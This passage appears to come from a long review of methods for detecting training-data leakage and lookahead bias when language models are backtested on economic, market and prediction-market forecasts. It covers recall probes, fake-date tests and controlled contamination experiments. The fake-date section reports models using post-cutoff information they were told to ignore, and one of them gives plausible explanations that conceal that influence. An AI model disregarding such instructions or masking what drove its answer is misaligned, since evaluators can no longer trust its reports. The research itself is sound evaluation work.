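The samples after the cutoff are small, with only six quarters for GDP. A small error also doesn't always mean the model remembered the value. Unemployment changes slowly, so anyone who knows a recent figure can guess the next one to within a few tenths of a point. The S&P 500 is a clearer example. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues included the index's two previous closing levels in the prompt, the average error after the cutoff fell from 16.87% to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% before it. But GPT-4o still got the direction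 of the daily change right more often before the cutoff (81%) than after it (54%). A recall test that supplies recent values should therefore score the change rather than the level.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that nobody can measure a model's forecasting ability on outcomes it saw in training. The evaluator wants to know what the model would have answered if its training had stopped on the as-of date, but can only observe the model whose training continued. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real forecasting error or an imitation of what forecasters wrongly believed at the time. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't help, since the evaluator can't see whether it complied. The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, any answer from the observed model is compatible with every possible answer from the model with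 the earlier cutoff. For example, if Llama-3.3-70B predicts that Kodak's shares will rise, that doesn't tell us anything about what the same model with a cutoff of June 2020 would have predicted.

I think this is right about a single forecast, but an evaluator who makes further assumptions about how memory affects forecasts can learn from patterns across thousands of them. The argument also applies only to tasks where later knowledge could change the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. Learning about the 2008 crash wouldn't change which company name an analyst extracts from a 2007 article, but it could change whether they judge a 2007 article about housing to be optimistic. A model trained on accounts of the crash may likewise read the housing article as more pessimistic.

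### Lookahead Propensity

Gao and colleagues do make such assumptions. They measure how strongly a model recalls each outcome, then check whether its forecasts work better where recall is stronger. In the Kodak example, they query Llama-3.3-70B twice:

- For the forecast, the model reads the headline about the loan and says whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price. These answers count as +1, −1 and 0. It answers "good".
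- For the recall query, the model sees only the company and the date, and answers "up", "down" or "unknown".

Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Gao and colleagues read these probabilities at the point where the recall answer begins and define Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, as

LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

For Kodak, almost all the probability is on "up", so LAP is close to 1. LAP measures whether the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model that gave "up" and "down" a probability of 0.5 each would have a LAP of 1 without recalling anything useful. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculate *P*(up) − *P*(down), which would be 0 for that model and is about 0.9999 for Kodak.

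They first checked whether these apparent memories contain real information, using 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The difference *P*(up) − *P*(down) predicted the next day's return, even though the recall query contains no news. In the half of the sample with the higher LAP, a change from a certain "down" to a certain "up" was associated with a return about 0.6 percentage points higher. The other half showed no detectable relationship. The 0.6-point difference is small compared with the 4.3-point standard deviation of daily returns. Kodak is therefore unusual, and many of the model's confident answers about less famous days must be poor evidence of what happened.

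#### From recall to contamination

To test whether the model uses these memories in its forecasts, Gao and colleagues estimate a regression:

return = *b*₁ × forecast + *b*₂ × LAP + *b*₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

They also adjust for the average return of each company and each date. In the stock data, the coefficient *b*₁, which measures how strongly the forecast predicts the return when LAP is 0, is 0.141. The interaction coefficient *b*₃, which measures how much stronger the relationship becomes when LAP is 1, is 0.162. A forecast of "good" rather than "neutral" is therefore associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when the model recalls nothing, and 0.303 points higher when it is as certain as it was about Kodak. The *t*-statistic of *b*₃, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is 3.64, above the conventional significance threshold of about 2.

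LAP varies a lot between days, with a standard deviation of 0.415. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP adds 0.067 percentage points to the forecast's effect, about 32% of the 0.209-point effect in a regression without LAP.

Why should a positive *b*₃ indicate contamination? Gao and colleagues assume that a contaminated forecast has the form

forecast = μ + γ*L*ε

where *L* is the strength of the memory, which they measure with LAP, and γ is the extent to which the model lets memories into its forecasts. If γ is 0, the forecast contains none of the surprise ε, so it should predict the outcome equally well at every level of LAP. If γ is positive, forecasts with a high LAP contain more of the surprise. Since the surprise is also part of the outcome, the outcome then moves more strongly with the forecast, and *b*₃ is positive.

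This reasoning works well for mild contamination but can fail for severe contamination. The strength of the relationship is the slope of the outcome on the forecast, or their covariance divided by the forecast's variance. Suppose the surprise has nine times the variance of the predictable part, and write *x* for γ*L*. The slope is then

(1 + 9*x*) / (1 + 9*x*²)

The slope is 1 with no leakage, 2.06 at *x* = 0.2, and back down to 1.10 at *x* = 0.9. A model with perfect recall predicts the outcome exactly, so forecast and outcome move one for one, as they do when there is no leakage. Gao and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the slope never falls as LAP rises. An evaluator can check that assumption by estimating the slope separately at low, middling and high LAP. The problem mainly concerns numerical forecasts. With a signal that can only be −1, 0 or +1, more leakage makes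 the sign correct more often.

#### Company investment

The outcomes in the second application are harder for a model to memorise. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the opening 1,000 words of earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 and asked it to predict whether each company would invest more or less. They compared its answers with the company's capital expenditure two quarters later, as a percentage of its assets. The recall query included only the company and the later quarter.

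The model usually abstained. Average LAP was 0.028, compared with 0.414 for share prices, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases. One of these was Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, when its investment rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of assets and the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.97. The interaction coefficient was again positive, and a one-standard-deviation rise in LAP increased the forecast's effect by about 12%. The *t*-statistic was 2.01, so this is much weaker evidence than the stock result.

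#### What happens after the cutoff

If LAP measures memory, it should fall to almost zero for dates after the training cutoff. It was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 recall queries about share prices in 2024, after the cutoff, and the interaction was no longer significant in either application. The headlines still predicted returns in 2024, with an effect of 0.436 percentage points, so memory can't account for all of the model's apparent skill.

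In one test after the cutoff, the difference *P*(up) − *P*(down) still predicted company investment, with a *t*-statistic of 2.98, even though the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The probabilities were around one in ten million, but tiny variations in them carried some information. With only three quarters of data, Gao and colleagues had to adjust for industries instead of individual companies, so the signal may have reflected lasting differences in how much companies invest. Evaluators should rule out this kind of background knowledge before attributing a recall signal's predictive power to memory.

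Volatility is a more serious alternative explanation for the stock result. Average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, a year of unusually large price movements. When prices move more, good news can go with larger gains even without any recall, which would also make *b*₃ positive. The proof rules this out only by assuming that surprises are equally large at every level of LAP. Adjusting for each date's average return doesn't rule it out, and neither does the test on 2024 data, because LAP barely varies there. Repeating the regression with each return divided by the share's recent volatility would help.

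LAP is still useful because it needs neither the training data nor a retrained model. It does need token probabilities, which open models provide but only some commercial services do. Without them, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers, though this is less precise. The regression shows whether a set of forecasts is contaminated, but not how large γ is or which forecasts are affected. The model's confidence in its forecast measures something different from LAP and can't replace it. When Gao and colleagues added that confidence to the stock regression, *b*₃ hardly changed.

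#### Why not test for the training text?

Another approach is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data, typically from how well the model predicts it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on seven small models with different training cutoffs, using 42,800 prompts about 50 large American companies. It checked whether the methods' scores could identify which models had training data extending to a given date.

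Some models produce higher scores than others on any text. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for this, the scores distinguished recall from forecasts about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Before the adjustment, the AUROC was as high as 0.99.

They also found a circular argument in their own earlier work. They had tested whether their combined score could tell dates before the model's cutoff from dates after it, but the score included each date's distance from the cutoff. That distance alone was enough for a perfect result, without detecting any memory. Roy and colleagues note that LAP avoids this mistake because its calculation doesn't use the cutoff. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so membership inference might work better on larger models, which tend to memorise more.

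### Changing the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a test that needs neither token probabilities nor the actual outcomes. They give a model the same economic statistics twice, once with the real date and once with a date far in the future. In one example, the US interest rate is 3.0%, economic growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. The model has to forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, other than these figures. Today's date is given as 15 May 2005, the date the figures come from, in the first version and as 15 February 2030 in the second.

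A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both versions, so its forecasts should have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the date has probably led the model to use information it was told to ignore. This is a counterfactual test in which the suspect information is the date.

The three-year gap between the knowledge limit and the real date is deliberate. Without it, the model could legitimately use background about the economy of early 2005 that it lacks for 2030. The second fake date test removes the gap by moving the knowledge limit to 15 May 2005. A difference between the forecasts can then come from later information or from this legitimate background. The background is still a problem for anyone estimating the model's future performance, because the model may then have much less background on current events.

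Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used statistics from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025 and generated 100 forecasts per version for interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed both tests on all three quantities, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic.

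For November 2008, for example, the prompt gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly read these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower values than with the fake date. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified this using only the figures in the prompt, and its argument looked reasonable, so a reader could not have detected the date's influence from that explanation alone. When the same figures came with a date in 2030, the model gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

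Failing the first test doesn't prove the kind of lookahead bias that matters for a backtest. Kimi-K2 broke the instruction by often referring to interest rate cuts and financial stress between November 2005 and November 2008, but a real forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about these events. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model may treat the forecast date as the limit on its knowledge. The second test avoids this confusion but can't separate later information from legitimate background. Reading individual answers gives the clearest evidence of leakage. In one forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

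The tests also assume that the date itself does not affect the forecasts. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the knowledge limit at August 2025 and compared forecasts for different dates up to 2035. Most differences were smaller than those between real and fake dates, but Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. The difference between real and fake dates remained significant when both used the same month. But for statistics from February 2025, switching between future dates changed some of Qwen3's forecasts about as much as switching from the real date to the fake one.

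Passing the test would not prove that a model is free of leakage either. The model might identify May 2005 from the combination of 3.0%, 3.6% and 3.5% and use the same memory in both versions. The method also requires many forecasts, with 144,000 in the first test alone.

### Partial and false memories

A model's memory of an outcome is often partial. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between 2023 and 2025. The models had to say whether they remembered each event and, if so, give its outcome and at least two supporting facts. A wrong outcome scored 0, a correct outcome with factual errors scored 0.5, and a correct outcome without errors scored 1.

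One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won an Emmy for best actress in a drama but gave the date as 22 September instead of 15 September. Memories with errors like this can still leak the outcome into a backtest. When the models recalled the right outcome but got some of the facts wrong, their Brier scores were close to zero, much as they were for error-free memories. An evaluator who counts only detailed, accurate recall will miss this leakage.

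The models also sometimes recalled the wrong outcome with some confidence, and their Brier scores on those questions were much worse. Leakage can therefore worsen a model's score as well as improve it. LAP doesn't distinguish true memories from false ones, since a model that confidently recalls a fall in Kodak's shares would have the same LAP as one that correctly recalls the rise. Bhaskara and colleagues also found that models made worse forecasts about new questions when they had misremembered the outcomes of similar past ones. Having no memory of the similar events was less harmful. The researchers caution that this is a correlation, and that gaps in the training data could cause both the false memories and the worse forecasts.

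Memorised outcomes are hardest to detect when a model recalls them only if the prompt contains the right cue. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for Apple's share price at the end of each month before the model's cutoff. Its average error was 36% when it received only the date, but 6% when it also received the prices from the previous two months. They conclude that a failed recall test sets only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. The smaller error is weak evidence for this, because the earlier prices also reduced the error after the cutoff, from 15% to 4%, by giving the model a recent price to start from. The direction of the price change is more informative. With the earlier prices, GPT-4o correctly identified whether the price had risen or fallen in 84% of months before the cutoff, up from 73% without them. After the cutoff, its accuracy with the earlier prices was only 56%,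 though that figure is based on just ten months.

Ordinary news text can also provide strong cues. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o roughly nine undated front-page headlines from a single issue of *The Wall Street Journal*, it identified the correct month and year for 90% of the days before its cutoff. A forecasting prompt often contains far more detail than a recall query with only a name and a date, so a model might answer "unknown" when asked about Kodak's shares on 29 July 2020 but recall the surge once it reads about the loan. LAP would be close to zero in that case, as it would if the model had learned only later context and not the outcome.

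## Does a score drop after the training cutoff prove leakage?

Since recall tests can miss much of what a model has learned, many evaluators look for leakage in the scores instead. They compare a model's backtest scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it does better on the earlier questions, they conclude that it had memorised some of the outcomes. The check is popular because it requires only a set of scores and a date. However, scores can drop after the cutoff even if the model memorised nothing, and may not drop even if it memorised a lot.

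### A check that clean models fail

Zhang and Stadie ran the check on questions where it should have found nothing. They collected 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on Metaculus, Polymarket and two similar platforms, and tested five leading models of 2025 and 2026. Each model's test included only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so the answers should not have been in its training data. Because some questions are harder than others, they measured how much each forecast improved on the crowd's:

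score = (*C* − *Y*)² − (*P* − *Y*)²

Here *C* is the crowd's probability before the question resolved, *P* is the model's probability and *Y* is the outcome. A positive score means the model beat the crowd. Each model's questions were then split at the median resolution date, and the two halves were compared.

Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The exception, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps were between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. So the size of the gap depended mainly on which months the test covered.

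One proposed explanation for the drop is recency. A model with a cutoff of June 2020 would know a lot about drug supply and government policy in July 2020, when Kodak announced its loan, and much less about conditions in late 2021. It would probably make better forecasts about July even though it had seen no outcomes from either period. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff date, so comparing scores before and after it can't separate their effects.

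This reading assumes that the stated cutoffs are accurate, and they may not be. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The cutoff may also describe only the main training run and leave out user feedback collected afterwards. GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Only the release date strictly limits how recent the training data of a model with fixed parameters can be.

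Zhang and Stadie argue that if one developer had understated its model's cutoff, that model's gap would not have collapsed with the others'. But a model whose training data ran two months past its stated cutoff would also lose its advantage once the test started in March 2026. Starting each model's test at its release date would be more convincing.

The effect of recency also varies between models and tasks. *FOReCAst* (2025), a forecasting benchmark that includes older models such as GPT-2, found that performance often stayed flat or varied irregularly as questions moved further from the cutoff. Evaluators therefore can't subtract a fixed amount for recency and treat the rest of a score drop as leakage.

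### Why more questions don't solve the problem

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't reveal how much leakage has improved them. Let *x* be a question's difficulty and *g* the time from the training cutoff to the resolution date, which is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. The measured average Brier score *m* is then

*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*)

where *m*₀ is the score the model would get using only legitimate information, and *L* is the improvement from leakage. They assume that *L* is zero after the cutoff and never negative before it. The inflation *B* is the average of *L* over the questions before the cutoff. Recency is part of *m*₀, which can vary with time in any way.

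The evaluator observes only *m*. The theorem states that the scores are compatible with every value of *B* in the range

0 ≤ *B* ≤ average of (1 − *m*) before the cutoff

The honest score before the cutoff could have been *m* + *t*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the measured score and *t* is any number between 0 and 1. At *t* = 0, the honest score equals the measured one and there is no leakage. At *t* = 1, the honest score is 1, the worst possible, and leakage accounts for all of the improvement from 1 to *m*. Every value of *t* is permissible and produces exactly the same data, so the data cannot favour one value over another.

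For example, if a model's Brier score averages 0.10 before the cutoff, the inflation from leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.90. Adding questions would measure the 0.10 more precisely without narrowing that range. The upper end is unrealistic because the model would have to be confidently wrong about everything without leakage. An evaluator could reasonably assume that, without leakage, the model would do no worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. But the inflation could still be anything from 0 to 0.15, so leakage might have contributed nothing or more than half of the model's apparent accuracy gain.

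The theorem also explains how a contaminated model can show no drop in performance after the cutoff. Suppose lower scores are better and, without leakage, the model would score 0.20 before the cutoff and 0.15 afterwards because the later questions happen to be easier. If leakage improves the earlier score by 0.05, the model scores 0.15 in both periods.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the wording of questions can also remove the drop. They used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. The eight models they tested did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, and accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher. When the team instead made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff. Three models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on a set of papers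 from an earlier study, and three lost 0.7 to 2.3 points on the team's own set.

In the team's own set, both kinds of question came from the same papers, so the models had equal exposure to the sources. The absence of a drop after the cutoff on rewritten questions therefore doesn't show that a model never saw the source. The score may still be free of inflation, because a memory that the model can't use to answer the rewritten question doesn't raise its score.

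### What a partial memory is worth

The Kodak example showed that even a partial memory can bring most of the benefit of full recall. The size of that benefit depends on how wrong the model would otherwise have been. Write *H* for the honest forecast, and suppose that leakage moves it a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome:

*P* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wY*

The remaining error is *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *Y*). If *b*₀ = (*H* − *Y*)² is the honest Brier score, the measured score is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the improvement is

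*L* = *b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens, so *b*₀ is 0.49. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast moves to 0.65 and the score improves by 0.3675, which is 75% of *b*₀.

If the honest forecast was instead 0.9, its score is only 0.01, and a memory of the same strength improves it by 0.0075, about a fiftieth as much. Leakage therefore inflates scores most for outcomes that were surprising and widely reported, such as Kodak's rise. Two models that have memorised the same share of a question set can have very different inflation, depending on which answers they memorised.

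The formula assumes that memories pull the forecast towards the truth, but Bhaskara and colleagues found that models also misremember outcomes. The 75% figure depends on squaring the error. In a coding test, where an attempt either passes or fails, Zhang and Stadie treat leakage as a probability *w* that the model reproduces a memorised solution. A model with a success rate of *p*₀ without leakage then gains *w*(1 − *p*₀), so *w* = 0.5 brings only half of the possible gain. In either case, the evaluator can't use the formula to correct a real score without knowing *w* and the forecast the model would have made without leakage.

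### Two references and a detector

Estimating the inflation requires outside evidence of how the model would have scored without leaked information. Zhang and Stadie develop two methods that can provide this estimate and a third that can only detect leakage.

#### A known cutoff

Regression discontinuity uses the cutoff itself as the reference. A model's background knowledge becomes outdated gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. The evaluator compares questions that resolved shortly before and shortly after it, for instance within 90 days on each side:

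*J* = Brier score just after the cutoff − Brier score just before it

If honest performance changes smoothly through the cutoff, the jump *J* is the leakage at that point. The method fails if the cutoff date is wrong or if something else changes abruptly on that date, such as the platform introducing a new type of question. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff. Extending the estimate to older questions requires an assumption about the whole curve of honest performance.

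Leakage can be large even when the score drops only slightly at the cutoff. Some questions resolve after the cutoff but had a practically certain answer before it, such as who would win an election with decisive polls, so the model does well on both sides. The training data may also contain little about events from the last weeks before the cutoff, because articles about them had not yet appeared or the developer had not yet collected them. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff when choosing clean questions. This is sensible for an ordinary backtest, but it removes many of the questions near the cutoff that regression discontinuity needs.

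#### A clean control model

Difference-in-differences compares the target model with a control that can't have memorised any of the outcomes in the test. The estimate is

*B* = (target's score after − before) − (control's score after − before)

Suppose the target's average Brier score goes from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's goes from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The target worsens by 0.08 and the control by 0.03, so the estimated inflation is 0.05. Adding this to the target's pre-cutoff score gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.17. The control doesn't have to be as accurate as the target, but the estimate is valid only if, without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount between the two periods.

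A weak control can break this assumption. If it is too limited to benefit from up-to-date background, its score hardly changes, and the calculation counts the target's benefit from that background as leakage. A control that benefits more than the target has the opposite effect and hides leakage. The evaluator can compare the two models' trends on questions where neither could have leakage, but can't observe what the target's trend would have been without leakage in the period when it may have occurred.

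Roy and colleagues initially presented their comparison of groups of models with different cutoffs as a form of regression discontinuity. They withdrew that description because models with later cutoffs also tend to have newer designs, different training data and different fine-tuning, any of which could affect the forecasts.

#### Paraphrases

A third method is to ask each question in several wordings, average the answers, and calculate the covariance between the forecast *P* and the remaining error *Y* − *P*. A model that moves part of the way to the truth leaves an error in the same direction as its move. In the example above, the forecast rose from 0.3 to 0.65 but was still too low. If the honest forecasts match the crowd's, the crowd is well calibrated and *w* is the same for every question, the covariance is

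*w*(1 − *w*) × average of *C*(1 − *C*)

This is zero when *w* is 0 and also when *w* is 1, since perfect recall leaves no error. The test therefore can't distinguish a clean model from one that has memorised every answer. It also gives the same result for *w* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.8, although the inflation is very different.

The test also requires well-calibrated probabilities. Language models are often overconfident, which makes the covariance negative even when there is leakage. On real questions, Zhang and Stadie found a significant positive result with one method of correcting for overconfidence but not with another. They had decided beforehand that the two methods must agree, so they treat the test as suggestive.

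### Planting leakage to test the methods

Nobody knows how much a commercial model has memorised, so Zhang and Stadie created models with known leakage. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model, on 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One copy, the treatment twin, was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the control twin on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so both gained the same background. The experiment covered 988 questions and excluded those that the original model already answered correctly with high confidence.

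For each question, they randomly chose whether training would include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies. The treatment twin's advantage rose steadily with this dose:

| Copies stating the outcome | Improvement in Brier score over the control twin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.003 (not significant) |
| 1 | About 0.01 |
| 16 | About 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.063 |

The result at dose zero shows that the extra training did not simply make the treatment twin better at all questions from that period. Hubble, an existing set of models, shows a similar pattern on ordinary benchmark questions. Its developers trained models from scratch with and without copies of the test questions. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies by about 40.

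The twins also provided a test of the inflation formula. At 64 copies, the improvement rose from 0.010 on the fifth of questions with the lowest honest error to 0.128 on the fifth with the highest. The formula's predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval for four of the five groups at 16 copies and three of the five at 64. The formula overestimated the improvement for the hardest group, where the model used its memory less. Matching the results required a *w* of about 0.5 for the easier questions and only 0.16 for the hardest.

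Zhang and Stadie analysed the twins as if they didn't know about the planted documents and found a jump of 0.052 at April 2026 for the treatment twin and 0.012 for the control. At a placebo date 120 days earlier, when nothing should have changed, the treatment twin's jump was −0.014. The new methods can therefore detect leakage and locate it in time. But the simple before-and-after check also worked, with a gap of 0.053 for the treatment twin and 0.001 for the control, so the experiment doesn't show that the new methods do better when recency is strong.

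The jump of 0.052 was also about twice the average improvement from leakage on individual questions, which was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the treatment twin learned to favour "no" even on questions it had not been trained on. This did little harm to its forecasts before April 2026, when about 17% of the answers were "yes", but made them worse afterwards, when 35.5% were "yes". Part of the jump therefore came from the later scores getting worse. Zhang and Stadie therefore interpret a jump in a real model as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, which can be larger or smaller than the inflation of the earlier scores.

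### Results on leading models

They then looked for jumps at the stated cutoffs of four leading models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. None of the jumps was significant:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Estimated jump | 95% confidence interval | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
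| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

The controls are not ideal because their training cutoffs are in January 2026. They could have memorised many of the same outcomes as the models under test, and subtracting their scores would hide any shared leakage.

A separate difference-in-differences test compared five models before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. The unadjusted gaps were all positive, ranging from 0.006 to 0.060. After adjustment for the control, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly positive. Zhang and Stadie repeated the test for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control. The estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, in line with the weak-control problem, though neither figure was significant. Qwen's documentation gives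 only "2026" as the model's cutoff, so July 2025 probably lies well inside its training period. If the model had memorised outcomes equally well on both sides of that date, the test would not detect the leakage.

#### The GPT-5.5 signal

In one comparison, Zhang and Stadie did find a sign of leakage. They compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with archived forecasts by two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. The forecasts came from ForecastBench, where models submit them before the questions resolve, so they can't contain memorised outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

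The result held up when they changed the length of the comparison period. When they moved the assumed cutoff 30 and 60 days later, the estimate fell to 0.037 and 0.005, almost exactly as expected if the real change happened in December. Moving it 60 days earlier gave −0.017 instead of the predicted 0.042, but left only 18 questions before the date. They also found a significant jump of 0.030 at a placebo date in April 2026, and jumps of up to 0.048 in either direction at other dates without a cutoff. The main estimate is larger than all of these, but it relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff.

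Bhaskara and colleagues date GPT-5.5's training cutoff to late 2024, about a year earlier than Zhang and Stadie do. If they are right, GPT-5.5 could not have memorised outcomes from autumn 2025, and something else must have caused the jump. They also date Claude Opus 4.7's cutoff to early 2025 instead of January 2026, which would put a possible jump in one of the controls close to the dates tested for DeepSeek and Kimi. The GPT-5.5 result is the best evidence of leakage in the study's forecasting tests, but it would be stronger if the developer confirmed the cutoff.

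#### A case with known contamination

A test that mostly finds nothing might be too insensitive. Zhang and Stadie checked this with a positive control, a case where other evidence already points to contamination. They used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labeled with their contest dates. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its cutoff of October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points more at its cutoff of April 2024. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested. After they adjusted for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's result remained significant, while Claude's became borderline.

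The method was less successful with newer models. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2-0905 showed no jump. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had significant jumps in April and May 2024 but not at its own cutoff in July. GPT-5 had a jump of −11.9 points, because the control models improved much more than it did on problems from after September 2024. This violates the assumption that the target and control would change together if there were no leakage, so the result can't be used to tell whether leakage affected GPT-5's scores.

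Even for GPT-4o, the jump can't be used to correct the overall score. When Zhang and Stadie extended the curve of performance without leakage to older problems, the implied correction for one version ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 points, depending on the shape of the curve and the period they used to fit it.

### What a null result rules out

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected leakage of a size that matters. The last column of the table of four models gives the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. The treatment twin's jump was 0.052, and for three of the four models, the test would have had less than an even chance of detecting a jump of that size. Their null results are therefore compatible with substantial leakage.

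The confidence interval shows which effects the data exclude only if the comparison is sound. If it is, GPT-5.4's interval, which ends at 0.007, is good evidence that its leakage is very small. But the controls may have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide leakage. A difference in recency could also hide it, and the difference in trends on the clean questions was too uncertain to rule this out.

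*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) treats its own null result with similar caution. GPT-4.1's success rate was 74.4% for one group of periods and 72.8% for another, and the groups differed in how likely the model was to have seen the answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate ran from −5.3 to 8.5 percentage points. Because the groups also differed in number of papers and possibly in difficulty, this interval does not bound the effect of contamination.

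A model can even have clear memories while its forecasts show no detectable benefit. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) had language models read statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates. They fed these readings into a statistical model that estimates economic growth in the current quarter, and tested it on 2012 to 2024. The baseline for each document was a small language model trained only on text from before the document's year. Using models with later training data changed the typical error by between a 0.9% increase and a 3.4% decrease, but the test could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8% to 13.1%. The statistical model was also no better than a running average of past growth, with or without text, so it was a poor tool for measuring what memory adds.

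Arunkumar and colleagues then gave the models only a date and asked whether growth in that quarter had exceeded 2%, similar to the recall queries behind Gao and colleagues' Lookahead Propensity. Seven modern models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The reference models, which could not have memorized the answers, had a combined AUROC of 0.48, and six of the seven modern models scored significantly higher. These results are good evidence of memorization, even though its effect on the forecasts was too small or too variable to measure.

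The experiment also shows why chance is a poor baseline. A model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on outcomes after its cutoff. It could have done this by associating certain dates or periods with strong growth. Comparing a modern model's 0.66 with the chance score of 0.5 would therefore overstate how much the modern model remembered.

### Studies that rely on a drop in performance

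Several studies nevertheless interpret a drop after the cutoff as leakage. Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, had language models manage a simulated portfolio of five large technology companies, including Apple and Tesla. The test covered April to September 2021, which was within the standard models' training data, and July to December 2024, which Benhenda treats as after their cutoffs. The measure of bias is "alpha decay", or how much a model's return relative to simply holding the shares changed between the two periods:

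| Model or strategy | Excess return in 2021 (percentage points) | Excess return in 2024 (percentage points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| Pitinf-Large (stated cutoff January 2020) | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Random trading | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
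| Following moving averages | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |

The last three strategies are simple rules that don't use a language model, so memorization can't affect their results. Those results still moved up or down by about 10 points. Differences between the two periods can therefore produce changes about half as large as DeepSeek's, even though holding the shares returned about 25% in both. Benhenda reports no confidence intervals, and a portfolio of five related companies over two six-month periods provides very little data for estimating them.

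The Pitinf models serve as a control. Their results hardly changed, and subtracting Pitinf-Large's change from DeepSeek's leaves a difference of about 23 points. But interpreting this difference as leakage assumes that the two models' results would have changed in the same way without it. Pitinf's cutoff was more than a year before the first period and over four years before the second, so its background knowledge was out of date in both. Llama's training data covered the first period and ended only about half a year before the second.

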